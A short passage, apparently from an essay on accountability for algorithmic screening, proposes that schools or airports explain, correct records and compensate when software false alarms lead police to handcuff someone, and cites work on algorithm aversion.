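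A school or airport could do the same for someone police handcuffed over a false alarm. It would tell the family what the software flagged, what staff did with the alert and which step went wrong, correct any police or disciplinary record, and pay for losses such as a missed flight. The person also needs someone outside the institution to hear a complaint. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among the causes of resistance to algorithms, and a student who must pass through a gate every morning has very little agency.
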